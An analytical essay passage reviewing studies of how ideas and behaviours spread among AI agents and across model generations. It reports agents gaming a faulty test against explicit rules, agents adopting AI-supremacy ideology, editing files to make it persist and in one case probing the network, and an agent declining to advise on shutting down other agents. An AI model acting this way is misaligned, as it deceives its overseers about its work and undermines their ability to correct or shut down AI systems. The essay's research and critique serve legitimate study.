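A change that harms people needs an enormous advantage elsewhere to spread when people do nearly all the copying, but only a tiny one when they do very little of it.

### Indifference is not hostility

One reader thought the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion. Most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to copy them, so those ideas should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, yet the Xhosa are numerous. Another reader asked why an idea that didn't need people to copy it would be harmful to them rather than neutral.

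I think the second reader is right about what selection would do. If harming people makes no difference to whether an idea is copied, selection neither favours nor opposes the harm, and most ideas that agents passed around would probably be as irrelevant to human welfare as a convention for naming files. But an idea could still do harm that doesn't help it spread, as bird flu does when it kills farmers. Selection would favour harm whenever it helped an idea get copied, for example if the idea led agents to take computing time that a hospital was using.

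People also decide which systems run. An agent that gives up its coding work to spread an ideology earns its owner nothing, and the owner can erase its memory or switch to another model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o even though some users were devoted to it. As long as people pay for the electricity and chips, an idea that ruined those people would also shut down the machines that copy it. This protects paying customers more than other people, because an owner has less reason to shut down an agent whose ideas harm only strangers.

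Kulveit seems to accept much of this. Direct self-destruction, like that of the Xhosa, seems to him a less likely danger than ideas that persuade people to put resources into spreading them through AI. His examples include people giving their wealth to AI systems because they believe AI should succeed humanity. But such an idea needs people with wealth to give, so the old limit would still apply for as long as AI systems depended on those people. The argument is strongest for a future in which AI systems run and pay for themselves.

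### Six agents on a coding project

Researchers have begun to test whether agents pick up ideas from each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. They set up teams of six agents that shared a software project. One agent started with an ideology and could only message its teammates. The other five had ordinary coding tasks, a shared workspace and their own private memory files.

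After 30 turns, the researchers warned the agents that they were about to lose their memory of the session and let them write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as having adopted the ideology only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the ideology.

Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The benign ones generally spread in all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

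In one trial about whales, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned their coding project into a plan for translating whale sounds. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often edited files to make the message last, and in one of 20 trials an agent began probing the surrounding computer network. Agents that had started with no ideology also discussed converting or excluding teammates who hadn't joined. This resembles the desire to recruit and the intolerance of rival ideas that help ideas last among people.

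The ideologies spread much less well when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest. In the other trials, most of the spread came directly from an agent that did nothing but preach, which is weaker evidence of contagion than a few converts persuading others would be.

### Where agents keep an idea

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired agents for short conversations and wiped their chat history after each one. An idea could reach the next conversation only through an agent's files. One file held the agent's description of its own character and goals. The agent could edit this file, and the software added it to the agent's instructions each time the agent started up.

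In tests where the idea was to carry out an action, such as creating a file containing an advertisement, 88% of the agents that adopted the idea stored it in that file, and the other 12% stored it elsewhere.

| Where the agent stored the idea | Next agent adopted it | Agent didn't try to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| In its character and goals | 55% | 23% |
| In another file | 17% | 68% |

An idea with a 55% success rate keeps growing if each holder meets about two new agents, while one with a 17% success rate needs about six. Roughly, an agent with the idea in the 55% file wants something, while an agent with it in the 17% file only has a note about it. The agents weren't randomly assigned to a file, so those that chose the first may have been more receptive anyway. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that an idea spreads better when it reaches whatever sets its holder's goals.

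The researchers also checked whether ideologies affected how agents handled other requests. After an agent had picked up the idea of AI welfare, someone asked it for tips on shutting down some outdated agents. It replied that it wasn't the right one to advise on this. An answer like that is better evidence of a changed preference than a memory file, which might only record what the conversation was about.

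The idea's spread depended heavily on circumstances. Agents with coding tasks often forgot to pass it on, and agents who thought they were on a social network trusted strangers less. A short paragraph warning of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" gave agents near-total immunity. In many cases, an agent with the warning persuaded the other agent to delete the idea from its files. The warning was a regulatory trait, since it changed how readily agents copied others, and it could evidently be passed on. The study doesn't report how many more agents the warning would have reached.

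More capable models weren't always more resistant. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on anything that copied itself, even a harmless message, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues also couldn't spread ideas through posts alone on their own copy of Moltbook, the social site for AI agents. On the real site they found several attempts but no great successes. They conclude that the threat is real but limited for now.

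The messages that spread were full of consciousness, resonance and persistence, much like the writings of spiral personas. Selection can't be the main reason, because models used these themes about as often in new messages that hadn't competed with any others. The themes seem to help messages spread a little. When the researchers steered two open models towards them, agents with an ordinary enthusiasm, such as a love of books, contacted other agents more often. This looks like a stronger urge to share, although the steering vector may also have directly encouraged spreading messages.

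### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can spread without the agent recruiting anyone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

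Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Far more cheated in teams, because they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The table combines results from three experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
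| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The agents may have learned a method, since a teammate's cheat showed them code that passed the tests when no honest solution did. They may also have concluded that the rule didn't apply. The second explanation has good support. When one sentence told single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work. Neither explanation requires an agent to want anything new. Similarly, a driver who sees everyone speeding past a police car may conclude that the police aren't enforcing the limit, and drive faster without liking speed any more than before.

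Vaid came closest to testing for a changed preference by giving agents a second problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference may reflect a lasting change, but the agents could also still draw on the earlier record, which remained in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance.

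Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

So this was mostly copied behaviour. The cheats also spread without anyone promoting them. When the cheating agent recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 teammates cheated, and without the recommendation 54 did. In an experiment where the system hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Once the system had marked it as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

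Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so copying may depend on the task as well as the model.

Before the second problem, researchers could tell agents that a person will read their code and reject any cheat. Agents that had cheated only because they had learned that the system tolerates it should then stop. If they kept cheating, that would be some evidence that their goals had changed.

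### Stories that models retell

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had language models, instead of people, pass texts along transmission chains, and measured properties such as length, toxicity and positivity. Small biases that hardly showed in a single reply built up over a chain, and texts drifted towards what the models tended to write. The drift was stronger with open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

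In the agent chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideologies drifted similarly over up to ten steps. One message began as a request that agents write down their views on AI rights and treat each new agent as having worth. Late in the chain, the position on rights was gone and only the practice of recognising the next mind remained. A message about American dominance began with the claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark about depending on a common type of processor and operating system. Another, on AI supremacy, took on the helpful manner in the agents' default instructions and became an offer to write monitoring scripts.

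These messages often lost their original ideology but kept the part that got them copied, and they went on spreading just as well. Chain letters changed in much the same way, keeping their request for copies while the names and stories changed. If someone released an ideology among agents, the agents might therefore still be passing on messages a year later that no longer contained it.

Some messages kept their content, mostly because agents copied the text exactly instead of paraphrasing it. Sperber objected to treating ideas like genes because people rebuild an idea each time they hear it. Agents can rebuild ideas too, but they can also copy a page without error, which few people could do from memory. Exact copying lets selection act on fine details that human retelling would have blurred.

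### From model to web page to model

Ideas can also pass from one generation of models to the next. A model produces text, people quote it or write about it, and a company trains a later model on what they wrote. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe this as a loop in which AI systems learn from human data and then influence the behaviour that produces the data they learn from next.

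In a harmless example from Kulveit, Google's AI suggested in May 2024 adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The suggestion came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article as a reason to use an eighth of a cup of glue. An AI that cites an article has probably just looked it up, so this loop may have run through web searches rather than training. That would make the loop faster, but also easier to break by removing a page from the search results.

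A better example of the slow version is Sydney, a chatbot character that appeared by accident in Microsoft's Bing search in early 2023 and became famous for declaring love to users and threatening them. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but by then people had posted its messages and journalists had written about it. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) asked 12 models for fables about animals. In one version of the test, the only other instruction was "You are Sydney".

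Newer models could imitate the character, and they seem to have inherited one of its accidental habits. The original Sydney repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a badly chosen software setting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't have that problem, but it wrote in the same repetitive way as Sydney when it played the character. Milička and Bednářová offer this as an illustration rather than a full analysis of style, and parallel phrases are common in fables anyway. Counting such repetition in all 4,536 texts, with and without the instruction, would show whether the models did inherit the habit.

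This is good evidence that a description of a character can pass from one model to later ones, but the later models took on the role because someone asked. A model may be able to play a character without wanting what the character wants, as an actor can. Sydney would count as an idea that changes what models want only if later models behaved like it unasked, and did so more often because of those texts. A company could test this by training two copies of a small model, one with the Sydney material and one without.

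### Do people's views narrow?

A loop of this kind could slowly reduce the variety of views if models favour some opinions and people then repeat them. Suppose each new model overstates a view's popularity by 5 percentage points compared with the text it learned from. Suppose also that a share *f* of that text repeats what the previous model said, while the rest comes from people whose opinions haven't changed. The total overstatement eventually settles at 5/(1 − *f*) points.

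| Share of training text that repeats the last model | Eventual overstatement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 25 points |

Independent human writing limits the error. But if people's opinions follow the models, their writing shifts too, and the error can keep growing.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues looked for this narrowing using simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of the conversations after new versions came out, as their hypothesis predicted. This is a useful early result, but new versions also attract new users and new uses. If many new users arrive at once for help with code, the conversations become less varied even if nobody's views have changed. A sudden drop also fits a change in the product better than a slow change in what people believe. A stronger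 test would survey the same people before and after a release, along with similar people who don't use the model.

Even a real narrowing might have other causes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which large groups of people invented categories from scratch and ended up with surprisingly similar ones, even though individuals differed considerably. It also points out that researchers increasingly measure culture with the same models that are changing it, and argues that this makes culture's future harder to predict. In a study of narrowing, a model used to judge diversity may miss differences it wasn't trained to detect, so human judges should read at least a sample.

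### Memetic capture

Sahoo calls the danger that Kulveit describes "memetic capture" and proposes a set of remedies. In memetic capture, AI agents gradually displace people from producing, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture. Culture then no longer mainly serves human flourishing, and people can no longer recognise what has happened.

The last condition makes the concept hard to test, since people who say they are happy with a culture full of AI may be right or may be captured. Sahoo therefore proposes an index that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a loss. It would combine the share of popular culture that people make, the share of distribution decisions they make, the time they spend with other people instead of AI, and the diversity of what AI produces. A large fall in any of these within a year would trigger an official review.

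The rest of the plan is far more ambitious. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding priorities for each kind of AI product. Regulators would turn these into legal standards, including audits of training data, payments to human creators and a ban on designs that exploit people's capacity for attachment. New kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release, and an international body would coordinate the rules.

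Sahoo offers formal arguments for the plan but says they are not empirical claims. One is that a new type of product causes no cultural harm while it awaits permission, which is true because nobody can use it yet. Another is that a minimum level of diversity in AI output would prevent a monoculture. But Sahoo measures that diversity relative to current human culture, so AI's score can rise when human culture becomes less varied. Suppose people work in 16 equally common styles and AI uses four of them equally. On Sahoo's measure, a ratio of entropies, AI scores 0.5. If people later use only those four styles, also equally, the score rises to a perfect 1, although three quarters of the styles have gone. Sahoo acknowledges this problem and says that assemblies would have to reset the standard.

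As evidence, Sahoo says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. Field experiments on social media feeds support a weaker claim, though they couldn't measure a platform's effect on a whole society.

The evidence for the proposals is uneven. It is strongest for limits on designs that encourage attachment, because of the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. A rule that AI systems must identify themselves seems reasonable but may achieve little by itself, since flattery swayed people about as much when they thought a human had written it. There is no trial of binding assemblies for cultural AI, and they are also risky, because a government that can decide which cultural products to allow can use that power against its critics. The index would be the cheapest to try. A country could start by recording how much time people spend with AI,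 before giving anyone the power to act on the figures.
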